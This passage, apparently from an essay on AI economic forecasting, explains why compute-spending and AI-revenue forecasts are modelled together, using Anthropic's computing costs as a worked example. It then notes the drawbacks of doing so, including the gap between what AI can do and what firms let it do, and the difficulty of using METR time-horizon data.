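The main benefit of such models is that they prevent forecasters from combining assumptions that can't all be true. For example, someone working on the two forecasts separately might assume that Anthropic's computing costs keep growing fourfold a year while AI revenue stops growing. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing. After three years of fourfold growth, it would spend $2.6 trillion a year, about a third of the total wages of US jobs that can be done from home. Without revenue growth, investors would have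 to supply almost all of that money.

Forecasting both outcomes together also has drawbacks. A mistake about how quickly investment responds to revenue affects both forecasts. Davidson's three-year period starts when AI *can* do a fifth of jobs, which could be long before firms let it do them. Both models use effective compute rather than time horizons, so to add METR's measurements to either, a forecaster would need to know what share of jobs an agent with a given horizon can do.
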